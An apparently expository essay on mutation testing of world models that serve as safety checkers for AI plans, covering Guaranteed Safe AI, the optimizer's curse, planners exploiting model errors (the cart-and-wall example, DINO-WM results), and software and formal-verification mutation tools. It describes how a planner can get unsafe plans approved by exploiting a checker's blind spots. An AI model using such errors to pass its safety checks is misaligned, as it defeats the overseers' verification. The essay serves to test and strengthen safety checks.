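# Mutation testing of world models used as safety checkers

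## World models that check plans for safety

A world model describes how actions change the world, precisely enough for a computer to run it or reason about it. Some proposals for safe AI use one to check plans. An AI system proposes a plan, a checking program works out what the plan would do in the model, and the plan goes ahead only if the result there is safe. A system that searches through many plans may find one that passes because the model is wrong about something the plan relies on. Engineers can estimate that risk by planting known errors in a copy of the model and counting how many get past the checks. Software testers have long used this method, which they call mutation testing.

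### Model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest statement of the gatekeeper idea. Its design has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification according to the model. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, but the design also allows weaker kinds, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computing time.

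For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would cover the rest of the car, the other road users, the weather and the time of day. The neural networks that steer can stay opaque, because the assurance comes from checking what they propose. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to testing alone because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

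Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a sizeable public effort to build the tools. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million in funding, and part of its work is on certificates showing that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. The programme began in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. It has since changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because David Dalrymple, then its director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million this freed into verification tools and made cybersecurity the first application.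 Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Ammann wrote in that thesis that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will need to audit these carefully. This applies directly to world models. Making proofs easier to produce does not make the assumptions true. The academic literature has the same weakness. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviewed methods that build safety checks into learning and found that they assume an accurate model of the dangers, need complete knowledge of how the environment behaves, or fail to scale.

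### What a guarantee covers

A proof from the verifier shows that the plan never breaks the specification in the model, but not that the model matches the world. Systems engineers describe this difference as verification versus validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, glosses verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" The verifier in a guaranteed-safe design addresses the first question.

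Andrew Dickson based an objection on this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof about the physical landing.

The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants the point but replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. The model must be a sound overapproximation, which means it allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model might specify only that a component's temperature is below 50 degrees. If the real temperature does stay below 50, a plan that is safe across that whole range is safe in the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle people in the same way. The model would give a set of things a person might do, without predicting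 which, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for every one of them.

Using wide ranges in a model is a good reply to the complaint that models are imprecise, but it works less well against omissions. A modeller who never thought of a hazard will not have widened any range to include it, so the model's ranges will be too narrow where that hazard matters.

Where some error is unavoidable, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including it in the calculated probability of safety. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one error per thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. However, $\epsilon$ has to hold for the plan actually chosen. An error rate measured on ordinary behaviour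 will be too low if the planner tends to choose plans that run into the model's errors.

The deployed system also has a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a cautious backup controller when the two diverge. This works when the first visible discrepancy comes early enough for the backup controller to prevent at least some of the harm.

### Proved models and models that fit the data

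Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how far they can be trusted, given where they came from. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read ranks low. Causal models that a machine has learned and people have tested against established science rank higher, followed by models that human experts have audited in full, and then by models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. Only this last kind comes with a proof about the model itself, and that proof still relies on facts that physics does not supply. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells.

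Few working models come with a proof of that kind. People accept them because they have matched data, a procedure that is easiest to see with a code world model. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and some records of random play, and asked it to write the game as a program. A referee then ran the program and the real game side by side over the recorded moves. Each mismatch went back to the language model as an error message, for up to five rounds by default. If the program reproduced every sampled transition, it passed, and a search algorithm then used it to plan.

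Such a check is an acceptance test, but it is easy to confuse with a proof, partly because people use the same words for both. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes a program that imitates an unfamiliar puzzle game. A component called the "world-model verifier" checks that the program reproduces observations from earlier attempts. This check is useful, but a wrong program can pass it. The system also compares prediction with observation after each move and stops at the first mismatch, but by then it has already made the move.

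Testing a world-model program on sampled games checks it only in the positions those games reached. Aguilar Martín calls the untested remainder the verified-vs-correct gap. The samples come from random play, but the planner does not play at random, so it can reach quite different positions. In one test game, a tiebreak rule settled about one in forty random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. A program without that rule would look nearly perfect on random records. However, Aguilar Martín found that in small games with complete rules, programs that passed the test were also right in the positions the planner reached.

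Comparing a world model with data tests its predictions, but a safety argument needs more than accurate predictions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that learned models usually leave out assumptions about operating conditions. For example, a car may have been shown to be safe in good visibility with working sensors, but its world model may not represent what happens when either condition fails.

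### Why planning favours a model's errors

Broadly, a planner is any search procedure, policy or AI system that looks for plans that score well in a world model. It does not choose plans at random, so a small average error in the model does not necessarily mean the danger is small.

Following *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of why planners with visual world models fail, write the cost that the model assigns to a plan $a$ as

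$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

the real cost plus an error that may go either way. The planner picks the plan with the lowest $c$. A plan can have a low $c$ because it is good, or because $\epsilon$ happens to be very negative, and the planner has no means of telling which. Take a hundred plans that are all equally bad, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The one that comes out cheapest will on average look 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a thousand plans the figure is 3.2.

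Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states it for planners: even a model that is right on average about every candidate overrates the one it scores highest. The overestimate is at least as large as the expected regret, the value lost by not choosing the best plan. This is because the model scores the chosen plan at least as high as the truly best plan, whose score is correct on average. The chosen plan's score therefore averages at least the best achievable value, so any shortfall in the plan's real value is part of the overestimate.

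*Search or Scoring?* concludes that when a world model's errors are small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, a failure means the planner never tried a good plan, and more search helps. When the errors are large, the best-scoring of many candidates is usually the one the model overrates most, and more search mainly improves the predicted score. These results assume a fixed set of candidates, whereas real planners adapt their candidates as they go. A missing hazard is a large error, because the model leaves all of the accident's harm out of the plan's score.

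In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how plans got worse during a single search. In one of their tasks, an agent must go through a door to reach another room, using DINO-WM, a learned model that predicts the features of future camera images. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. The failures on this task arose because the training data contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and the planner in effect exploited those errors.

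That was close to the worst case. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. A more sophisticated optimizer also does not always do more damage. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared each plan's predicted return with its actual return. All the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount, and the paper found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer to a sampling planner made it exploit the model more than sampling alone did.

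Theory does not settle how often exploitation will happen in a given case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models $T$ and $T'$ exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In words, one model prefers the first policy and the other prefers the second. The paper proves that on large sets of policies such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank all policies alike or one of them is indifferent between them all. It also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size. But a reversal somewhere in the set of policies need not be dangerous, and a particular planner need not find it. Those are questions for measurement.

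### The cart and the wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives a small but complete example. A cart starts near the middle of a straight track and can push itself left or right for eighty steps. A small reward lies some way to the left. A reward about three times as large lies further away to the right, behind a wall. If the cart reaches the wall, it stops dead.

The program that simulates the cart represents the wall with a single branch, which puts the cart at the wall and sets its speed to zero if its next position would be at or past the wall. Without this branch, the program still matches the original exactly on every run in which the cart never touches the wall. Random pushes mostly leave the cart near its starting point, so a batch of random runs may well include no contact with the wall, in which case comparing the two programs on that batch would show no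 difference.

A planner using the original program sends the cart left for the small reward. With the altered program, it drives the cart right because it predicts that the cart will coast through to the large reward. In the real system, the cart ends up pinned against the wall, as Aguilar Martín's experiments confirmed. The published example has rewards but no safety specification, and adding one would not help. If the specification forbade hitting the wall, every plan would satisfy it in the altered model, which has no wall, and a verifier could correctly prove this.

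The test generalises this example. The experimenter provisionally treats a world model as the truth, calling it the reference model, and plants one known fault in a copy, called the mutant. The first step is to check whether the usual acceptance test rejects the mutant. The planner then searches the mutant, and the experimenter tries its chosen plans in the reference model. If a plan passes in the mutant but fails in the reference model, and passes only because of the fault, the planner has found an exploit. Because the experimenter knows where the fault is, unlike with a real modelling error, they can tell whether the acceptance test detected it and whether the planner used it.

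The result of a mutation test can depend heavily on which faults the experimenter chooses. The faults should be realistic. A programmer or a language model might forget a wall, whereas a cart that accelerates forever would hardly survive a first look. It is harder to say how detectable the faults should be. Crude faults make the checks look better than they are, and testing with faults that no check could find mostly measures the experimenter's skill at hiding things. The number of faults matters too. A detection rate based on five faults is very imprecise, while testing five thousand may take more planning runs than is practical, and many of them may be the same fault in slightly different places.

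## Mutation testing in software and in formal verification

A program can pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests are too weak to reveal its errors. Mutation testing measures how weak the tests are. The tester makes many copies of the program, puts one small known error into each, and runs the same tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes, the tests would have missed that error in the original too.

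### Mutants, kills and the mutation score

Testers usually generate the errors with mutation operators instead of writing them by hand. These operators are rules such as "replace one comparison sign with another" or "delete a statement". *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an operator as a function that takes a program and a location in it and returns the program with a change at that location. One change gives a first-order mutant, and several changes give a higher-order mutant. The testing tool discards mutants that do not compile and runs the tests on the rest. A test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on it, and a mutant survives if every test passes.

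Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
min(a, b):
    if a < b: return a
    else:     return b
```

Changing the condition gives three mutants, which return the following values on three possible tests.

| Condition | min(4, 4) | min(3, 5) | min(5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < b (original) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| a > b | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| always true | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| a ≤ b | 4 | 3 | 3 |

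The test (4, 4) kills no mutants, because all the versions return 4. The test (3, 5) kills the mutant with a > b, which returns the larger number. The mutant whose condition is always true returns its first argument, and it survives until someone adds the test (5, 3). Surviving mutants are useful because they point to tests that the suite lacks.

No test can kill the mutant with a ≤ b. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns a instead of b, which is the same number. This is an equivalent mutant, and the mutation score leaves it out:

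$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{valid mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

With the test (3, 5) alone, the score is 1/(3 − 1), or 50%. Adding (5, 3) raises it to 100%. If the equivalent mutant were counted, the score could never exceed 67%.

No algorithm can find all equivalent mutants. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues argued this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). If an automatic method could always produce tests that distinguish a program from every mutant that behaves differently, anyone could decide whether a mutant is equivalent by running both programs on those tests and comparing the results. That question is undecidable for most programming languages, so no such method exists. In practice, people sort the surviving mutants by hand or leave the equivalent ones in, and leaving them in makes the tests look worse than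 they are.

A mutant is redundant if every test that kills a particular other mutant also kills it. Redundant mutants add computing time but no information, and if most of them are easy to kill, they also raise the mutation score.

A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the altered code, the alteration corrupts the program's state, and the corruption shows in an output that the test checks. The test (4, 4) reaches the altered comparison in all three mutants. With a > b, the alteration doesn't corrupt the state, because 4 < 4 and 4 > 4 are both false. With the condition that is always true, the program takes the wrong branch, which corrupts its state, but both branches return 4, so the output doesn't change. Some tools save time by counting a kill as soon as the first two conditions hold, which is known as weak mutation testing. This can give wrong results, because (4, 4) would then count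 as killing the equivalent mutant.

The cart without a wall usually gets past random runs at the first condition, because few of them go as far as the wall.

### Why small faults might stand for larger ones

Real errors are not always small, so a high mutation score is informative only under some assumptions. The two usual ones go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that people write programs that are correct or close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

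Budd and colleagues argued that if a program is not correct, then by the first assumption some program close to it is. If the tests pass on the original and fail on every nearby program that behaves differently, those programs are ruled out and the original must be correct. There are far too many nearby programs to try, but the coupling effect would let testers try only a small subset, the mutants with a single simple change.

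*The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, uses a common statement of the coupling effect, that tests which detect all simple faults will detect "a high percentage" of the complex ones. The effect can fail through masking, where one fault hides the effect of another on particular inputs. Budd and colleagues treated the coupling effect as an open question to study language by language. They proved it for a restricted class of decision tables, which are programs that match a list of yes-or-no conditions to actions. The proof required every rule in a table to have a distinct set of actions. Without that requirement, they found a counterexample in which two tables disagree on one input but agree on a set of tests that kills every mutant of the first table.

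The coupling effect is a hypothesis, and for ordinary programs the evidence for it is empirical. Bartocci and colleagues judge that mutation results predict the detection of most high-priority real bugs, though not every bug.

The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to accept for world models, because someone who doesn't know about a hazard may leave out a whole mechanism rather than make a small slip such as mistyping a sign. Still, an error with large effects can be a small change in the program text. The cart's wall was a single branch, so an ordinary deletion operator would have produced the mutant without the wall.

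Testers also plant errors in fault seeding and fault injection, and the names are easy to mix up. In fault seeding, they plant a known number of errors and use the share that a search finds to estimate how many real errors remain. In fault injection, they put a fault into a system to see how the system copes. For example, an engineer might cut off a sensor in a simulated car to see whether the car still stops safely. Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, write that fault injection tests how robust a system is, while mutation testing measures how effective its tests are.

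### Altering a program and repeating the proof

Mutation testing can still be useful after a formal proof, because the proof covers every input but only the properties that somebody wrote down. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Mutation can reveal gaps in a specification. The engineer changes the implementation but not the specification, then reruns the proof. If the proof fails, the specification depended on the changed part. If it still succeeds, the specification did not constrain that part, at least not in the way the mutant changed it.

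Hardware engineers developed this idea for model checking, in which a program explores all the states a finite system can reach and checks a property in each. A model checker that finds a violation returns an example of it, but most tools stop if they find none, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi observe in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*. They count a part of the system as uncovered if modifying it can leave the specification true. Low coverage may mean that the specification is incomplete or that the system contains redundant parts.

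Chockler and colleagues suggest two ways of modifying a circuit. The first flips one signal in a single state and changes the transitions that depend on it. The second fixes a signal at 0 or 1 everywhere. These can give different results, since a specification may fail when a signal is fixed everywhere but still hold when it is flipped in one particular state. The simplest way to compute coverage is to run the model checker once for every modified circuit. Chockler and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that shares work among the variants, most of which are nearly identical. Their later paper, *Coverage metrics for formal verification* (2003), adapts to formal proofs each of the coverage measures that engineers use in simulation.

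They also insist on separating the system from its environment. Flipping an input signal makes no sense, because the environment sets its value and the system must handle every possible value. A world model's inputs are the planner's actions, so by the same reasoning, a mutant should leave the available actions unchanged and alter only their consequences.

A related problem is vacuous satisfaction. The property "every request eventually receives an answer" is true of a system in which requests never occur. Similarly, the proof that no plan hits the wall is vacuous in the cart model that has no wall.

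Todorov, Taha and Boulanger give a small example in *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*. A program takes two integers and returns the first if the first is positive or the second is negative, and otherwise returns the second. Their tool made 22 mutants of the program, and they added properties to the specification one at a time.

| Property added | Mutants killed so far |
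|---|---|
| The output equals one of the two inputs | 5 of 22 |
| If the first input is positive, the output is the first input | 14 of 22 |
| If the second input is negative, the output is the first input | 16 of 22 |
| If neither condition holds, the output is the second input | 22 of 22 |

After the second property was written, a coarser method that reports which equations a proof needs showed complete coverage, but eight mutants still survived. The proofs needed every equation, but not every part of each one. In one surviving mutant, for example, the program always returned the first input, which satisfies both properties.

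### MutDafny and the cost of survivors

Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write down what a method requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that the code keeps the guarantee. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that mutates the code and runs the verifier again. Thirty of the tool's 40 mutation operators come from testing tools for other languages, and the other ten are based on corrections that Dafny programmers had made to their own code.

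One of their examples is a method that should return the elements common to two arrays. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it does not require every common element to be in the result. Deleting the `if` block that adds elements to the result leaves a method that always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it. Requiring the result to contain exactly the common elements removes the gap.

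The tool generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. The average program had a mutation score of 82%, excluding invalid mutants and those on which the verifier ran out of time. The 30,459 surviving mutants were too many to read, so Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 survivors in methods that had a guarantee about their output. This took one person eight hours. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original and 77 pointed to five weak specifications. They could not classify the other 50. One of the weak specifications guaranteed that inserting a value into a search tree produced a valid tree, but not that the tree contained the new value.

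These results support the method, but they also show how much work it takes. More than half of the survivors in the sample were harmless, and it took about fifteen informative mutants, on average, to reveal one gap. The 82% is also hard to interpret because equivalent mutants remained in the denominator. Kills can be misleading too, because some changes to a loop stop Dafny from proving that the loop ends. Dafny then rejects the mutant even if the specification has little to do with the program's purpose.

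Mutation can also be applied to the specification, as Black, Okun and Yesha do in *Mutation Operators for Specifications* to generate tests. Suppose a specification states that after every request the system eventually becomes busy. Dropping the condition gives the stronger claim that the system always eventually becomes busy. A model checker can refute this by finding a run in which no request arrives and the system stays idle, and that run becomes a test case with known correct outputs. Many mutants led to the same test, so 879 mutants of a specification for a car's cruise control produced only 24 distinct tests.

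### Proving that a survivor matters

The remedy for all this hand-sorting is to look for an input on which the survivor and the original give different outputs. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, automated that search. Let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that a specification permits for input $x$. They call the specification strong if $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. Suppose a mutant $M'$ satisfies the same specification as the original $M$, and there is an input $x_0$ with

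$$M(x_0) \neq M'(x_0).$$

Both outputs belong to $A(x_0)$, so the specification is weak. Anyone can check this by verifying the two programs and running them on $x_0$.

One method in their data computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. The method came from a benchmark in which its specification was labelled as strong.

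DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification is strong. If it cannot, it generates mutants, keeps those that still verify, and runs them alongside the original on up to about 200 sampled inputs. It automatically classified the specifications of 3,570 of 3,910 methods, 515 as strong and 3,055 as weak. Detecting a weak specification this way requires suitable inputs, which can be hard to find when a method accepts only, say, strictly increasing lists of positive numbers. Silva and colleagues therefore built many such conditions into the sampling.

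For 324 of the remaining methods, the mutation score was the tool's only evidence of whether the specification was strong. Further work determined which specifications were strong and found the score to be a poor guide. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 had scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Meanwhile, 21 of the weak ones had scored 100% because the mutation operators did not happen to produce a fault that the specification allowed. An input on which two verified programs give different outputs avoids both problems.

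The crudest operator, which replaces a method's entire body with default outputs as in the ladder example, was also the most efficient. It alone exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications, using 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of operators would have generated. This is probably largely because many specifications in the benchmark require very little. Such crude mutants would presumably expose fewer weaknesses in a specification that experts have already reviewed.

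A safety specification should usually be weak in DafnyCert's sense. "Do not hit the wall" should allow many different plans, so two controllers can both satisfy it and still drive differently. The test should be whether a fault can lead to a violation, because testing for any difference in output is too broad.

Bartocci and colleagues narrow the definition accordingly. Let $P$ be the original program, $P'$ the mutant and $\varphi$ a safety property. A test $t$ counts as killing the mutant only if

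$$P(t) \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad P'(t) \not\models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means that the run satisfies the property. If no possible test can do this, the mutant is "trivially different" with respect to $\varphi$, and the score leaves it out along with the equivalent mutants. In one of their experiments, the property set upper limits on the speed of a car and its engine. Several tests made a mutant of the transmission system produce different speeds without exceeding a limit. Ordinary mutation testing would have credited those tests with a kill. But if the fault had been in the real system, a check of the speed limits on those tests would have passed.

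### Models of physical systems

The transmission system was a model built in Simulink, a commercial tool for building a system as a diagram of connected blocks and simulating its behaviour over time. Its companion Stateflow describes decision logic with states and transitions. Mutation operators for these tools change, for example, a constant in a block or a comparison in a transition. Mutation testing of a world model is technically similar, since it also involves altering an executable model and running it forward.

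Kavak and colleagues tried the method with DUCO, a Belgian company that makes ventilation systems, and reported results for three production models. A test killed a mutant if it triggered one of the checks that DUCO's engineers had built into the model. The tool generated 459 mutants, of which 209 survived. The scores for the three models were 82.0%, 41.0% and 95.7%, without excluding equivalent mutants.

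The tests for the first model already exercised every decision and condition, yet 16 of its 89 mutants survived. A test can run code without checking the result. On the second model, the best single test killed 40.1% of the mutants, and all 21 tests together killed 41.0%. The company's usual coverage measurements had not revealed that most of those tests were redundant for finding this kind of fault.

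Equivalent mutants caused the most trouble. Many came from an operator that switches a block between element-by-element and matrix multiplication, which give the same result when the block multiplies its signal by a single number. Kavak and colleagues wrote a filter for such cases and found it more practical than general methods. A standard method for ordinary code is to compile the original and the mutant and check whether the compiled files are identical. This can't be applied directly to Simulink's model files, and generating code from the models and compiling it would have been slow. The researchers also tried simulating both versions on a large automatically generated set of inputs and labelling mutants "likely equivalent" if no difference appeared, but this took too long on large models.

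Time was a problem even without this step, since running the second model's 324 mutants against its tests took 3.6 hours on a laptop. The engineers also wanted to know which written requirement each killed mutant related to, but companies keep their requirements in many formats, and connecting even one of these to the tool took a lot of work. The tool could not edit Stateflow transitions directly in DUCO's version of the software, so it had to alter their text without producing malformed expressions or changing comments.

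These difficulties would probably carry over to world models, especially the running time, since a planner may need thousands of simulated steps to choose one plan. The results carry over less well because DUCO's three models represented control components. Their mutants were faults in what a controller does, whereas a fault planted in a world model changes how the simulated environment responds to the controller's actions.

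### When the mutant judges the plans

In all of this work, tests or proofs check the altered program or model. A world model is checked only until it passes the acceptance test. After that, the planner and the verifier use it to check plans.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, distinguishes altering what a checker reads from altering the checker itself. Most studies that grade a checker by mutation alter what it reads. Planting a fault in a world model does both, because the model is the input to the acceptance test and also the checker for the plans.

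A check can therefore reject a mutant, or a planner can exploit it. Rejection is an ordinary kill. The mutation score counts only kills, so it does not measure exploitation. An experimenter can also look for both outcomes in the same mutant by running a planner on a model that the acceptance test has already rejected, which would show what the test had prevented. A mutant may also meet neither outcome, if no check detects its fault and the fault is of no use to the planner.

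The change of roles also reverses Bartocci and colleagues' definition of a kill. They look for a run that is safe in the original and unsafe in the mutant. This suits a faulty controller, because the mutant represents the software that would actually run. When the mutant is a world model, the reference model represents what would actually happen, so an exploit is a run that is safe in the mutant and unsafe in the reference model.

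This affects which mutants to keep. By Bartocci and colleagues' definition, the cart model without a wall is trivially different from the original with respect to the rule against hitting the wall, so their score would leave it out, even though it is the dangerous mutant for a planner. Their tests could easily kill a mutant with an extra wall in the middle of the track, but with respect to that rule, this mutant would only make the planner too cautious.

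Searching for an exploit also differs from searching for a killing test. A tester can run the original and the mutant side by side and look for disagreement. The planner has only the mutant and searches for plans that score well under it, so it can find an exploit without any sign that the two models disagree.

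## Kinds of planted error, and when a planner can exploit one

To plant faults in a world model, an experimenter must choose what to change and then determine whether the change could make an unsafe plan pass. Formally verified models of physical systems are a good source of candidates, because their proofs use explicitly stated assumptions.

### Assumptions in verified models

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give a compact example, a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine computer control with physical processes.) The controller either accelerates at rate $A$ or brakes at rate $B$, and it chooses again after at most $T$ seconds. A disturbance $d$ adds to the acceleration and may take any value between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$. The position $p$ and speed $v$ change according to

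$$p' = v, \qquad v' = a + d,$$

where $a$ is either $A$ or $-B$. If the obstacle is at position $o$, the safety specification is $p < o$. The worst disturbance pushes the car forward while it brakes, so the car is sure to stop in time only if

$$o - p > \frac{v^2}{2(B - d_{\max})}.$$

The controller may accelerate only if this would still hold after $T$ seconds of the strongest acceleration the model allows. Fulton and Platzer insist on covering the whole range of $d$. A disturbance with a probability of 5% may still occur on a long drive, so a safety argument must include it.

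The proof relies on the equations of motion, on the values of $B$, $T$ and $d_{\max}$, and on conditions such as $d_{\max} < B$, without which the brakes might not slow the car. An experimenter could plant a fault in any of these. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists similar quantities for wheeled robots, including the minimum braking power, the longest delay before the controller reacts and the top speed of any obstacle. Its proofs use symbols in place of numbers and hold for every permitted value. If someone enters the wrong braking power for a particular robot, the theorem is still true, so the prover will not detect the mistake.

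The proofs also make assumptions about the obstacles, which depend on the guarantee. A guarantee that the robot never collides with anything assumes that obstacles stand still. If obstacles can move, the basic guarantee is only that the robot will have stopped before any collision, and the proof assumes a top speed for the obstacles. If the robot must also leave them room to stop, the proof needs their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time as well. A stronger guarantee about moving obstacles therefore relies on more assumptions that could contain a fault.

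### Three families of faults

A wrong-dynamics fault keeps every mechanism of the reference model but changes how one of them computes the next state from a state and an action. A missing-hazard fault removes a mechanism that can cause a violation, so the mutant matches the reference model exactly until a plan triggers that mechanism. A loosened bound either enlarges the set of outcomes that count as safe or shrinks the set of outcomes the model treats as possible.

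| Family | Mutation operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | Bias a constant | The brakes are a third stronger than they should be |
| Wrong dynamics | Reverse a sign | A downhill slope slows the car |
| Wrong dynamics | Remove a delay | The brakes act at once instead of after half a second |
| Missing hazard | Delete an obstacle | The road is clear |
| Missing hazard | Delete a branch | No special rule applies on ice |
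| Missing hazard | Delete a failure mode | Brakes never overheat |
| Loosened bound | Raise a safety limit | A battery may reach 60 degrees instead of 50 |
| Loosened bound | Narrow an uncertainty range | Wind never exceeds 10 m/s, when it can reach 15 |

Tools for mutating Simulink models already provide many of these operators. In *Simulink Mutation Testing using CodeBERT*, Zhang, Ghobari and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature and found ten patterns that alter a single block, including changes to constants, arithmetic and comparison operators, initial conditions, sample times and the conditions for moving between states. They generated their own mutants with a language model. In a Simulink model that controls the liquid in a tank, the language model mixed up the labels for the low and high safety levels. It could also introduce a timing fault by changing "before" to "after" in a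 transition rule.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) has a useful format for specifying faults. Each of its "mutators" has a precondition, which determines where it applies, and an effect, which produces a wrong next state. In one example, an agent moves through a solid obstacle. The paper uses these false states to test whether a learned world model assigns a higher probability to the true next state than to the false ones. Each false state is a single wrong prediction, so a planner could not build a plan on it. A fault meant for a planner to exploit has to take effect every time its precondition holds.

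Missing hazards also occur in published safety rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, has a formula for the gap a car must leave behind the car in front. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the original formula compares only where the two cars stop. A follower with better brakes can hit the leader while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's.

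For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The leader brakes at 4 m/s², and the follower continues at the same speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The leader needs 50 m to stop and the follower 45 m, so the formula requires no gap. But the follower gains 4 m on the leader before their speeds are equal, so if it starts 3 m behind, they collide. Koopman and colleagues added a separate case to the formula to cover this. An operator that deletes the case would restore the original formula and reintroduce a mistake that people really made. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, later proved the original rule safe, but one of their preconditions was that the leader's maximum braking exceeds the follower's minimum. This excludes the crash, so the proof doesn't cover a leader with weaker brakes than that.

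"Loosened bounds" covers two mistakes that are easy to confuse: relaxing a safety limit in the specification and narrowing an uncertainty range in the world model. Raising a battery's limit from 50 to 60 degrees changes which predictions are acceptable but not the predictions themselves. Now suppose the limit stays at 50 and a heavy load can warm the battery by 5 to 15 degrees, but the mutant allows only 5 to 10. The mutant then omits the hottest outcomes. With either fault, the checker would approve a heavy load when the battery is at 38 degrees, even though the battery could reach 53.

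A measured rise of 12 degrees would contradict the narrowed range, but no measurement can contradict the raised limit, because the limit does not predict anything. Finding that fault requires knowing why the limit was 50.

### When a fault is exploitable

Let $M$ be the reference model, $M'$ the mutant, $S$ the specification and $\Pi$ the set of plans available to the planner. Write $M, \pi \models S$ if every run that $M$ allows under plan $\pi$ satisfies $S$. The fault is exploitable if

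$$\exists\, \pi \in \Pi: \quad M', \pi \models S \quad\text{and}\quad M, \pi \not\models S.$$

A planner can exploit a planted error in the model if some available plan is safe in the mutant but unsafe in the reference model. This is Bartocci and colleagues' condition for a kill with the two models swapped. If the experimenter instead replaces the specification $S$ with a looser one, $S'$, and leaves the model $M$ unchanged, the planner can exploit the error if some available plan satisfies $S'$ but violates $S$ in $M$.

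The definition requires only that an exploit exist, whether or not a planner would find one or an acceptance test would have rejected the mutant first.

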